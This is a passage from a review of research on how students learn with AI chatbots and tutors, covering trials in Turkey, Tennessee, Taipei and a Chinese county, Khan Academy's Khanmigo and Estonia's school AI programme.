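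People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the other group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. These gaps are probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who could not do fractions could solve three with the chatbot but not without it. In the second experiment, they avoided this problem by testing everyone beforehand. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the chatbot. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the gap in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be chance. A third experiment used reading-comprehension questions. People who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for those who had not, and skipped 8%, compared with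 1%.

In all three experiments, people solved less on their own after using the chatbot. The evidence that they gave up sooner is weaker, since it was clear only in the reading experiment and the flawed first one. GPT-4's mistakes are unlikely to explain all the harm in Turkey, because the chatbot in these experiments was accurate and people still did worse after using it. Supplying GPT Base with the teachers' solutions would therefore probably not have been enough to make it safe.

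Liu and colleagues also asked participants in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems alone and skipped 13%. The 27% who wanted hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people without AI. This matches the Turkish experiment, where hints did no harm and brought no visible gain. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison is much less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. The 12% who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that had no chatbot. Since leaving the chatbot unused cannot have taught them fractions, they were presumably more able or more determined in ways that the short test beforehand did not detect. The people who asked for answers may have been less so.

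Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. Once people have seen a chatbot finish a problem in seconds, doing one by hand feels slower and more tiresome than before. And people who have not struggled through problems on their own do not find out what they are capable of. Both reasons are plausible for children too, but the experiments tested neither.

Copying answers could harm the Turkish pupils more than the adults. The adults had learned fractions years before and perhaps lost a little practice and patience, whereas a 15-year-old who copies an answer about parallel lines may never learn the method. On the other hand, the pupils' exam counted towards their grades, so they may have tried harder than the adults, who could skip problems without penalty. The adults took the test immediately, so nobody knows how long the effect on them lasted.

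Younger children may use chatbots this way less often. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. After ChatGPT appeared, the time high-school pupils spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 31%. It fell by 9% among middle-school pupils and did not detectably change in Grade 5. These records don't show who used a chatbot, but they are a reason not to apply results from 16-year-olds or adults directly to 10-year-olds.

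### One school, four sessions and an old model

The weakness of the 2023 model matters less than it seems to. Error rates have fallen since then, and in one more recent trial, described by No More Marking, an AI tutor made errors in just 0.14% of its messages. But a chatbot that is always right is more tempting to copy from, and Liu's participants did worse after using an accurate one. An up-to-date model would raise the practice marks, because GPT Base would no longer get half the problems wrong, but pupils could hand in nearly perfect work and be no better prepared for the exam.

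A more serious limitation is that the exam came right after the practice, at a single school, when chatbots were still new. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that the team tested one tool with fairly simple instructions and that much more work is needed on long-term learning. Four sessions cannot show what happens after years of use. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as the exam results of a Chinese county where pupils chose their own chatbots for two and a half years.

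An ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards, and they kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. AI saved students time on writing, and they spent it reading and looking things up, which is how people learn about a new topic. A pupil practising equations does not benefit in the same way, because solving the problems is the practice. The undergraduates were also older than the Turkish pupils, and possibly better at managing their own work.

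Later trials in schools have mostly tested chatbots that hold back answers. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a team from Google DeepMind and the mathematics platform Eedi compared AI with human tutors in British secondary schools. The AI drafted each message and a human tutor checked it before the pupil saw it. Pupils corrected their mistakes at least as well as with a human tutor alone. But the result is little evidence of how pupils would do with an AI that nobody was checking, or of what they could do weeks later, since the researchers measured success on the questions that came next.

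The best test of whether hints can do more than prevent harm comes from Tennessee. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), again including Sungu, studied more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. All used the same practice software, with videos, feedback and worked solutions, but only some had an AI tutor that gave hints. Both groups therefore had correct information, which removes part of the ambiguity in the Turkish comparison. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, the pupils had one 50-minute session and took a test a week later.

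Some pupils in each group also had to get three questions in a row right before they could move on. This rule was meant to make copying pointless, since a pupil who extracts an answer from the tutor still faces the next question alone and so has a reason to understand the explanation. Among pupils under this rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first type of problem they had practised. That gain was only marginally significant, so it may be due to chance. There was no difference on problems they had not practised.

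With the AI, these pupils answered fewer questions and took longer over each, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. As in Turkey, success in practice was a poor guide to learning. The three-in-a-row rule by itself produced many more runs of correct answers during practice but no clear gain on the test.

Oreopoulos and colleagues say it is unclear why GPT Tutor brought no gain in Turkey, and suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers. But the message logs show that pupils wrote to GPT Tutor more as the sessions went on, which doesn't fit that explanation well. A simpler explanation may be that the comparison group was also practising under good conditions. Those pupils were solving well-chosen problems, with a textbook and a lesson fresh in their minds, and a tutor has to be good to improve on that. Still,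 pupils often avoid hint-giving tutors when they can, as Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found with Khanmigo in *One Click Away*.

Another way to improve on GPT Tutor is to change the problems instead of the hints. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues including Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, reports on a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All 770 pupils in the analysis had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made a substantial effort. For half of them, the software also chose the difficulty of each new problem based on their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot. The others went through a fixed series from easy to hard. Pupils with the adaptive series scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without AI.

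This is close to teaching within Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, since it keeps pupils on problems they can almost do. But both groups had the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that having one was better than having none. According to The Hechinger Report, the pupils were volunteers on an optional course that could help their college applications, and many had programmed before. A better choice of problems may not be enough for pupils who paste in a question and copy out the answer.

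## A county in China: two and a half years of pupils choosing their own chatbots

The school trials in Turkey, Tennessee and Taipei lasted five months at most, and researchers chose the chatbot. At home, children pick their own and may use it for years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, examined the school records of 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, most of whom started using chatbots on their own, at different times. The pupils who used chatbots handed in better homework in less time but did much worse in exams.

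The pupils live in a county in central China with more than a million people and an annual output per person of just under $6,000. The Zhongkao exam at the end of grade 9 determines which high school they can attend, and the Gaokao exam at the end of grade 12 determines college admission.

Almost none of the pupils used generative AI in September 2022, when the records begin. By June 2025, about 80% did. Adoption sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. The most popular chatbots included DeepSeek's and its rival Doubao, both of which are for a general audience.

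### Comparing pupils before and after

In June 2025 the local education bureau asked pupils in a survey whether they used generative AI and when they had started. Teachers told them to look up the date they had registered with the app. The bureau also supplied marks from monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, and the times when pupils opened and handed in each assignment online.

Strömberg and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in scores among pupils who started using AI in a given month and subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who never started. For example, pupils who started in January might average 100 in December and 82 in June, while pupils who never used AI go from 100 to 98 because the June exam was a little harder. The estimated effect of AI would then be a loss of 16 points, the 18-point drop minus the 2-point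 drop.

This works only if the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but the months before pupils started using AI give some indication. Future users then scored only about 0.2% higher than pupils who never used it, and the two groups' scores rose and fell together. The groups also had similar family incomes and similar shares of boys and girls.

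### Better homework, worse exams

| Measure | Change after taking up AI | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | +18% | +1.9 |
| Time per homework assignment | From 64 to 45 minutes | – |
| Monthly exams | −20% | −1.4 |
| County-wide exams (grades 9 and 12) | −23% | −1.3 |
| High-school entrance exam (Zhongkao) | −24% | −1.5 |
| College entrance exam (Gaokao) | −18% | −1.3 |

*Estimates by Strömberg and colleagues, as a percentage of the average score among pupils not using AI. The entrance-exam figures are for pupils who had used AI for two years or more, the others for roughly six months of use or more.*

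Monthly exam marks fell only a little at first and reached their lowest level after about six months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the decline was gradual partly because pupils needed time to learn how to get their homework done with a general-audience chatbot, whereas the pupils in Turkey had one with the problems already loaded. They also suggest that gaps in learning built up as pupils used the chatbot for more of the course.

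The entrance exams cover several years of work, so a pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it. The average loss in June 2025 was about 7% on each exam across all users, many of whom had started recently. The loss reached 18% and 24% only among pupils who had used AI for two years, so a one-term study would have missed most of it.

The evidence for this slow build-up is weaker than the evidence on monthly exams. Pupils sit each entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not track how a pupil's loss grew over time. Instead, they compared pupils who had started at different times. Those who started before the summer of 2023 were unusual, because few others in the county used AI then. Early starters also tended to have higher marks, and pupils with high marks lost more. A second calculation, which adjusted for class and family background, gave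 losses of 23% and 14%.

### Which subjects and pupils lost most

The losses were largest in social sciences, especially politics and geography, at 27% on average. They were about 22% in mathematics and science, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. This order is odd because 66% of pupils said they used AI for mathematics and 55% for English, but only 30% to 40% for any other subject. If copied homework fully explained the losses, they should have been smaller in politics than in English. Perhaps politics and geography homework is easier to copy in full, or perhaps pupils who took up AI began to put less effort into school generally.

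Pupils in grades 7 to 9 lost 24%, compared with 17% in grades 10 to 12. Teachers told the researchers that the older pupils did more of their work under supervision and faced tighter limits on AI. In the ALEKS mathematics records from the United States, by contrast, time on word problems fell much less in middle school than in high school. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, measured those changes across all pupils, including those who never used a chatbot, whereas the Chinese figures cover only users. Both findings could hold if younger children are less likely to outsource their homework but lose more when they do.

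Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. Boys lost slightly more than girls, mainly because they used AI for longer. The third of pupils with the highest marks before AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for the lowest third, possibly because strong pupils had been learning more from their homework.

### How to recognise outsourced homework

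Strömberg and colleagues inferred homework outsourcing from how long an assignment took and what mark it received, without reading the pupils' chats. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes, and those who spent longer did better in both homework and exams. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. They got very high homework marks, similar to Chinese chatbots' scores on such questions, and very low exam marks. Pupils who had stopped trying would also finish early, but they would not get high homework marks.

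The researchers counted users who spent less than 50 minutes on homework as outsourcing it, and those who spent less than 45 as outsourcing it fully. By this rule, 58% of all users outsourced their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% did, and 50% did so fully.

Outsourcing also made homework marks misleading. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks did worse in exams. Most teachers saw a pupil's results in only one subject, where a drop of this size is unusual but not alarming. A drop this large across all subjects hardly ever happens without AI. Pupils and parents could see it, but they may not have connected a gradual decline with the chatbot.

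Some users kept working for 50 to 65 minutes. Their exam marks were about the same as those of pupils without AI who worked equally long, and their homework marks were higher, so they were probably using AI for homework too. They had been average pupils before they started using AI. This result is the most useful one for designers, because if most of the harm comes from work that pupils stop doing, a product can try to keep them working. If chatbots instead made every hour of study less effective, the only remedy would be to use them less. The American undergraduates whom Contractor and Reyes studied had a fixed period for their assignment, so they spent the time AI saved them on reading, but a pupil at home can stop working.

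Commentators disagree about how to interpret this result. The Economist, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026), concluded that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it intelligently. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that pupils with AI do at least as well as others after controlling for study time. The education commentator Benjamin Riley (2026), in *The 50 percent problem*, objected that controlling for study time removes the study's main finding. Strömberg told Riley that the high exam marks of users who worked for 75 minutes or more came from only 20 pupils, each in a single month.

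Riley is right about the overall effect. Taking up a chatbot shortened the homework, so comparing pupils who spent equal time on it leaves out most of the harm. The comparison also shows no clear benefit, since the users who kept working did about as well in exams as other pupils. It can still help a designer, who may be able to influence how long pupils work, but it should not reassure a parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot, because most pupils who took one up ended up among the fast finishers. However, Riley overstates the scale by saying that half of all pupils fully outsourced their homework. The 50% refers to pupils who had used AI for more than five months, so it amounts to at most two-fifths of all pupils.

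The lost homework time is also too small to explain the whole fall in exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, while their marks fell by 20%. Pupils may learn more per hour from homework than from other study, because it makes them recall and apply what they have learned. Those who had chatbots do their weekend assignments probably also used them for smaller tasks during the week, and they may have followed lessons less well without the practice.

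So requiring pupils to spend longer on homework might not restore what they lost. Those who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot, and a time requirement would not give other pupils either of these.

### How far to trust the numbers

The pupils reported their own starting dates in a single survey. *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists this among the study's limitations, along with the indirect measure of homework time and missing information about exam quality. Wrong dates would probably not create the effect. If pupils had dated their first use too late, their marks would have started to fall before the reported date, but marks did not fall that early. If they had dated it too early, for instance by giving the day they registered rather than the day they began serious use, the decline would look more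 gradual but end up just as large. Pupils who hid their use from a survey sent by their teachers would have counted as non-users, making the estimated loss too small.

A more serious possibility is that something else both lowered pupils' marks and led them to take up AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes points out, for example, that children's marks often fall after their parents leave to work in another part of China. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large drops almost never happened without AI. Only five pupils not using it saw their average fall by more than 20% within six months. Family troubles severe enough to explain the results should have caused similar drops among non-users in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils did not yet use AI. Demombynes accepts that these troubles cannot fully explain the results, but thinks the true effect of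 AI could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

Teachers write the monthly exams and might have changed them as more of their pupils used AI. But the loss was about the same on county-wide exams, where all schools used the same questions, so any such changes probably had little effect on the result.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. A loss of 1.4 SD would move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about eighth from the bottom. Demombynes compares it with a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which found a gain of 0.31 SD. Strömberg and colleagues explain that the figure is high partly because they averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad marks partly cancel out in an average, so pupils' averages vary less than their marks in any one subject. The same loss of marks therefore equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone the loss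 was 0.84 SD, which would still move a pupil from the middle to about 20th from the bottom.

They also point out that a 20% loss is close to the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey, but the Turkish loss was only about 0.2 SD, a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics. Months of outsourcing should do more harm than four sessions with a chatbot, but a gap this wide needs checking elsewhere. The study covers one county, where pupils spend over 40 hours a week on schoolwork, and it left out about a tenth of pupils, mainly in remote villages. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its exact size may not hold in other countries.

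The losses also shrank over time. Pupils who had used AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023 but only 16% lower in June 2025. The loss shrank similarly among a fixed group who had all started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI cannot explain it. Pupils or teachers may have been adapting. But the total harm grew because many more pupils took up chatbots. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% by June 2025. Riley doubts that the improvement will last, because AI agents that companies now market to students can complete a whole task with hardly any involvement from the student.

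### Time on task as a warning signal

A homework platform that records when pupils open and submit their work already has the data needed to detect when pupils outsource it to AI. A sudden fall in a pupil's working time, together with a rise in marks, is a better signal than either alone. Since some children are always quick, the platform could compare each pupil with their own earlier work on similar tasks. It could then set one short question to answer without AI before treating the topic as learned. For example, a pupil who submitted 457 ÷ 9 in ten seconds might get 365 ÷ 6. The extra question gives some practice to a pupil who copied and takes only a minute for one who has become good at division.

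The ALEKS records suggest that time is a useful signal outside China too. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the time high-school and college students spent on each word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. Time on graph problems, which are awkward to paste into a chatbot, stayed the same. In college placement tests, the drop disappeared under supervision. Students in supervised tests also did worse on word problems after ChatGPT appeared. Their odds of a correct answer fell by 25% relative to graph problems, equivalent to going from 80% correct to 75%. The link to AI is indirect, and the placement tests covered different people from the practice records. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

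Sina Rismanchian, the fifth, told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report, where the FutureEd article first appeared, that using AI as a tutor should make a student spend longer on a problem. If a company advertises that children finish their homework faster with its product, that speed may therefore be a warning sign that they are not using it as a tutor.

Timing homework would miss many problems. The Chinese platform measured the time between opening an assignment and handing it in, so a pupil could copy the answers in five minutes and submit them an hour later. More pupils would do this once they knew that someone was checking. A pupil who works for an hour but leaves the one difficult step to a chatbot would look diligent, as would one who repeats the same mistake all evening. If a child has outsourced homework from the first day, there are no earlier, slower times to compare with. Timing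 would also raise false alarms, for instance when a disabled pupil gets speech-to-text software and can write as fast as the others.

Rismanchian and colleagues would rather give pupils more tasks that are hard to hand over to AI, such as plotting a graph on the screen, than watch them more closely. They concede that AI able to control a web browser will learn to do many of these tasks too. Strömberg and colleagues suggest giving more weight to closed-book exams, telling pupils how outsourcing their work harms them in the long run, and having parents and teachers pay attention to effort instead of homework marks. They do not expect better tutoring software to be enough. Chatbots designed as tutors were already available in China, often free or cheap, and most of these pupils used the ones that gave them answers.

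## Khanmigo in Tennessee: an AI tutor that pupils seldom used

Schools have more control over the AI that pupils use in lessons than over the chatbots they choose at home, and can put a tutor that gives hints inside practice software. Oreopoulos and Low tested such a tutor in a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils practised mathematics on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. They learned slightly more than other pupils, but they used Khanmigo so little that the practice itself probably explains most of the gain.

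### Two years of remedial lessons

The pupils were in grades 6 to 8 and behind in mathematics. Their schools already gave them extra lessons of 25 to 40 minutes a day, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these lessons on Khan Academy in 2024–25 and 2025–26. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and practice software that had no chatbot. Only four of the 18 schools used no software in these lessons.

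Khan Academy matched exercises to each pupil's level using their latest score on MAP, a test the district gives everyone each term. A pupil who got stuck could open a chat window beside the exercise and type a message or click a suggested one, such as "Help me check my answer". Khanmigo responded with hints and questions about that exercise but did not give the answer.

Pupils practised during lessons, so they did not have to find time or remember to log in, two common reasons that voluntary learning software fails. They still averaged only about 30 minutes of practice a week. Schools often shortened or cancelled the lessons, and the average includes pupils who had already left the remedial programme. Pupils still in the programme reached 45 minutes a week in the second year.

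### A small gain, probably from practice

MAP is separate from Khan Academy, so it served as the unassisted test. Over a school year, scores rose by about 0.06 SD more in the Khan Academy grades than in the others. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, enough to move a pupil from 50th to about 53rd from the bottom in a class of 100. The difference between the two years may be due to chance.

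These averages include pupils who left the programme because their scores had improved, about 40% of the sample by the last term. Oreopoulos and Low therefore also estimated the effect of a full year of active participation. In the second year, pupils in the chosen grades spent 61% of their terms in the remedial lessons, and dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives 0.14 SD. This figure is too high if pupils kept some of the benefit after leaving, because the calculation is based on the whole gain coming from terms spent in the lessons.

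Oreopoulos and Low calculated the gain of 0.14 SD by scaling up the result for all pupils. Comparing only those who stayed in the programme for the whole second year would have been misleading, because if the programme works, the pupils who gain most leave first. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, regards 0.14 SD as the figure that matters, but describes it as the gain among pupils who stayed. He is right that 14 of the 18 schools used rival software in the other grades, which makes a small gain more impressive than the same gain over worksheets alone.

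These figures don't isolate Khanmigo's effect, because pupils got the exercises and the tutor together. Oreopoulos and Low think the exercises produced most of the gain. The overall gain is within the 0.05 to 0.20 SD usually found in trials of mathematics software, including software from long before chatbots. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the tutor found that ten hours of practice raised MAP scores by about 0.05 SD on average, and by 0.09 SD in the classes that practised most efficiently. In the second year of the Tennessee trial, the gain from ten hours was about 0.08 SD. Among the pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week also gained more. After the researchers adjusted for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo gained no more than the rest.

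Neither comparison rules out that Khanmigo helped. Pupils who are behind usually gain less than others from an hour on Khan Academy, so a result near the top of the range is better than expected. Oreopoulos and Low credit the supervised lessons, but Khanmigo could have contributed. If chatting with it helped pupils master skills, controlling for the skills they mastered would hide that benefit. The best reason to doubt that Khanmigo mattered much is that pupils seldom used it.

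For a school district, the gain may be worthwhile whatever caused it, since the licence cost about $15 per pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring brings larger gains, of 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year, but costs several thousand dollars per pupil. Khan Academy used MAP scores to choose the exercises, so pupils may have practised what MAP happens to test. Oreopoulos and Low are waiting for results from Tennessee's own state test to check this.

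### What pupils did after a mistake

Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages from the second year to the exercises they were doing. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A session ran from the start of one exercise to the start of the next, and clicking a suggested message counted as writing. During the year, pupils still in the programme increased their weekly practice from 42 to 48 minutes, but had no more chats than before.

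Use seems to be even lower outside the trial. Only about 15% of pupils with access to Khanmigo engage with it, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8", when asked how the pupil got 48 |
| Click on a suggested message | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
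| Little effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Nothing to do with the exercise | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

*Messages that pupils sent to Khanmigo during exercises, as classified by Oreopoulos and Low, who slightly reworded the typed examples to protect the pupils' identities.*

The 14.5% figure probably understates how much pupils were thinking. Khanmigo's questions were short, so short answers were often appropriate, and a pupil who works out that a triangle is half of a rectangle may type only a few numbers. Nobody can tell from the records whether a pupil who typed only "10" calculated it or guessed.

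Pupils seldom started a conversation with Khanmigo, even just after making a mistake. When they did write after a mistake, they typically sent three messages. Unlike older tutoring software, Khanmigo did not give the answer at the end of its hints. This removed the temptation to click through the hints, but it also removed some pupils' only reason to open Khanmigo. One pupil told it to just give the answer, because they saw no point in redoing an exercise they had already got wrong.

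### Why pupils avoid asking

Asking for help takes effort now for an uncertain benefit later. A pupil who types "5 remainder 7" for 457 ÷ 9 and sees it is wrong can guess again in a second. To use Khanmigo, the pupil has to stop, describe the problem, read a reply and answer another question, for just one of many exercises. Economists use the term "present bias" for the tendency to choose what is easier now over what is better later. Oreopoulos and Low think present bias held pupils back, along with habit, low confidence and a lack of interest in the work.

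The pupil may also not know what to ask, since a pupil who knew that the zero was missing would have little need for a tutor. Wood saw the same problem with the algebra program, and Khan has come to a similar view. In the Miami Herald article *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he calls the tutor "a non-event" for many pupils and compares it to a teacher who waits at the back of a classroom for pupils to come over.

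On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after an exercise page loaded, so pupils no longer had to click to open it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote, whether or not they had made a mistake, which suggests that the click was not the obstacle. They only compared pupils' use before and after the change, so something else could have masked a small effect. But the result isn't surprising, because the window opened before pupils had made a mistake, and they still had to start the conversation.

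Khan Academy had already begun a wider redesign. It tested the new version with about 5,100 pupils in five American districts during 2025–26 and planned to give it to all its partner districts in summer 2026. Khanmigo now prompts pupils during practice to explain how they got an answer. Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* also describes a change to the rule against giving answers, under which Khanmigo offers only gentle hints before a pupil submits an answer but may walk the pupil through the work after a mistake. This is close to Wood's advice to give more help after a failure, and it gives pupils more reason to pay attention to the tutor.

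The new version also rewards practice. Khan Academy tells teachers that pupils earn gems, which unlock accessories for Khanmigo, and build weekly streaks. If practice produced the gains in Tennessee, rewarding more of it makes sense. But gems for finishing exercises don't particularly encourage pupils to work out what went wrong in earlier ones.

Khan Academy judges the tutor partly by whether pupils can solve the next problem on their own. This is a better measure than the number of chats, but a pupil may solve the next problem and forget the method within days. Khan Academy describes its early findings as promising but gives no figures.

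### A tutor that starts the conversation

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a more active tutor in the same county, in the trial of more than 6,000 pupils mentioned earlier with the Turkish experiment. They commissioned their own practice software, with a tutor called Numi that offered help without being asked. After a pupil's first mistake, Numi named the likely misunderstanding and began to go through the solution, asking a short question at each step. After later mistakes, it alternated between this walkthrough and showing the worked solution. Pupils could skip the walkthrough at any point.

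For 457 ÷ 9, a walkthrough of this kind might begin by asking whether the 5 stands for 5 or 50. The pupil only has to answer and doesn't need to know what to ask. Numi also had a button for help before the first attempt. It offered two possible first steps, one of them a common mistake, and then disappeared until the pupil had tried two more questions, so pupils could not rely on it for every question.

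Pupils used Numi much more than the Tennessee pupils used Khanmigo. Among those who also had to get three questions in a row right, the average pupil completed 2.3 walkthroughs and used the button twice in a single lesson, and 42% typed at least one real message about mathematics. The comparison favours Numi, because it was new to the pupils and they had it for only one lesson, while Khanmigo was part of the routine for months. Still, it suggests that lack of interest does not fully explain why the Tennessee pupils seldom wrote to Khanmigo.

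After a mistake, pupils under the three-in-a-row rule got the next attempt right 40% of the time with Numi and 32% of the time without it. On average, pupils with Numi needed 2.2 attempts to reach a correct answer, compared with 3.2 without it, but they took about eight minutes instead of five. Because they spent so long on mistakes, they were ten percentage points less likely to reach a fifth question. The figures on recovery are less reliable than the randomised comparison of test scores, because pupils with Numi made fewer mistakes and may have made different kinds.

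Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to separate the help pupils requested from the help that started automatically. Most of the small advantage after a mistake on the first question could have come from pupils using the help button on the second. After a mistake on the second question, pupils with Numi were 9.4 percentage points more likely to get the third right, and at least 5.9 points of this remained after the researchers allowed for use of the button. These calculations depend on assumptions about what pupils would have done otherwise, but they suggest that the automatic walkthroughs added something.

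On the test a week later, only the small, uncertain gain already mentioned remained. It came entirely from topics that the researchers rated as more difficult. That rating deserves little weight, because pupils without AI got 44% right on those topics and only 30% on the ones rated easier. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that the tutor helps most when pupils are unsure.

In FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, Oreopoulos says only that the study offers some hints that AI is better than no AI. One 50-minute lesson is a weak test of a tutor, and nobody yet knows whether such small gains would build up over a year. But the trial gives a reason to be cautious about Khan Academy's measure of success, because the advantage was 8.5 points on the next attempt but only about three points on a test a week later.

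The main drawback of the walkthroughs is that they take time, and some pupils may not need them. A pupil who mistyped the answer to 457 ÷ 9 learns little from eight minutes on place value. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest shorter walkthroughs, or starting them only when a pupil is likely to be stuck. A system could ask one small question first and continue with the walkthrough only if the pupil gets it wrong.

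### Encouragement from people

Schools could also leave the software as it is and have a person encourage children to use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of this approach with 355 elementary-school children who had an AI reading tutor. Some children used the tutor alone. Others used it in small groups with a helper who asked how they were doing, helped with technical problems and kept them motivated, but did not teach reading. The helpers were staff at after-school clubs in one district and middle-school pupils who did well in English in the other.

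The tutor's maker recommended using it for at least 30 minutes a week. Children working alone averaged about two minutes a week in the after-school clubs and five in the other district, where the sessions took place in school. Many never used it. A human helper added one minute a week in the clubs and about four in school, even though check-ins and reflection took up half of each session. Children with a helper also read 71% to 80% more stories. Their reading scores did not improve, but this is unsurprising because the helpers added less than two hours of reading over the whole trial.

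Robinson and colleagues also found that, among children working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be better readers already and were less likely to receive special education, so the children who most needed extra practice tended to get less of it. Having a helper made no detectable difference to whether a child ever logged on.

Reluctance to ask for help cannot explain most of this, because many of the children never got far enough to need help. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Robinson says that nobody knows why the children did not log on, and that teachers may have had them do other, perhaps more useful, things instead. The Tennessee schools largely solved the problem of getting children to log on by building the practice into compulsory lessons, but the children still had to do something with their mistakes once they were using the software.

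### Compulsory help and a child's agency

Starting help automatically seems to take a decision away from the child. Khan, in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, says that pupils "retain agency over whether they engage or not", because they can ignore the new prompts. A dean at one partner school calls the redesigned product the epitome of student agency, since pupils feel in control of their learning. But feeling in control is weak evidence of agency, which, as Voysey and colleagues define it, also requires informed decisions. A pupil who cannot tell why an answer is wrong is poorly placed to decide that no help is needed.

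By that standard, Khanmigo's original design gave pupils less agency than it appeared to. They were free to ask, but many did not know how, so that freedom was of little use to them. Children may also welcome a tutor that speaks first, as many pupils in the American summer camp and the Chinese survey about AI tutors said they would. Automatic help can still be the pupils' own choice if they agree to it in advance, just as they might ask a friend to wake them up.

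The better objection is that children need to practise noticing when they are stuck and asking for help. A tutor that always steps in does this part of the work for them, much as the video player did for small children when it started the next video by itself. None of these trials tested whether pupils became better or worse at asking for help. A cautious designer would therefore gradually reduce the interruptions as well as the hints. Numi might start a walkthrough after each of a pupil's first few mistakes, later ask only "Do you know what went wrong?", and finally wait for the pupil to ask for help.

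Requiring pupils to try another problem alone is easier to justify than requiring them to sit through an explanation, because they can still choose how to prepare. Pupils forced through an explanation can click along and give one-word answers without thinking. If the next problem is what's required, a pupil who sees at once that the answer to 457 ÷ 9 needs a zero can skip the walkthrough and go straight to 365 ÷ 6. A pupil who skips it out of impatience will probably get 365 ÷ 6 wrong and have a reason to accept help the second time.

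Numi's skip button and the three-in-a-row rule came close to this arrangement. But the rule gave pupils little choice about how long to practise, and it depended on a supervised lesson. At home, a pupil who finds the walkthroughs tiresome can have an ordinary chatbot solve all three problems.

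## Estonia's school AI app and its competition with ordinary chatbots

In January 2026, Estonia began giving about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils across the country free access to a version of ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints rather than answers. Many tried it, but they still used ordinary chatbots more.

### A national programme

The programme, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. This time the pupils already had the technology. In early 2024, 90% of upper-secondary pupils had used AI for learning, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Ten months later, 47% of teachers had still never used it in their work. Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap foundation, therefore says that the education system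 is leaping this time, more than the pupils are (Plantera, *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*).

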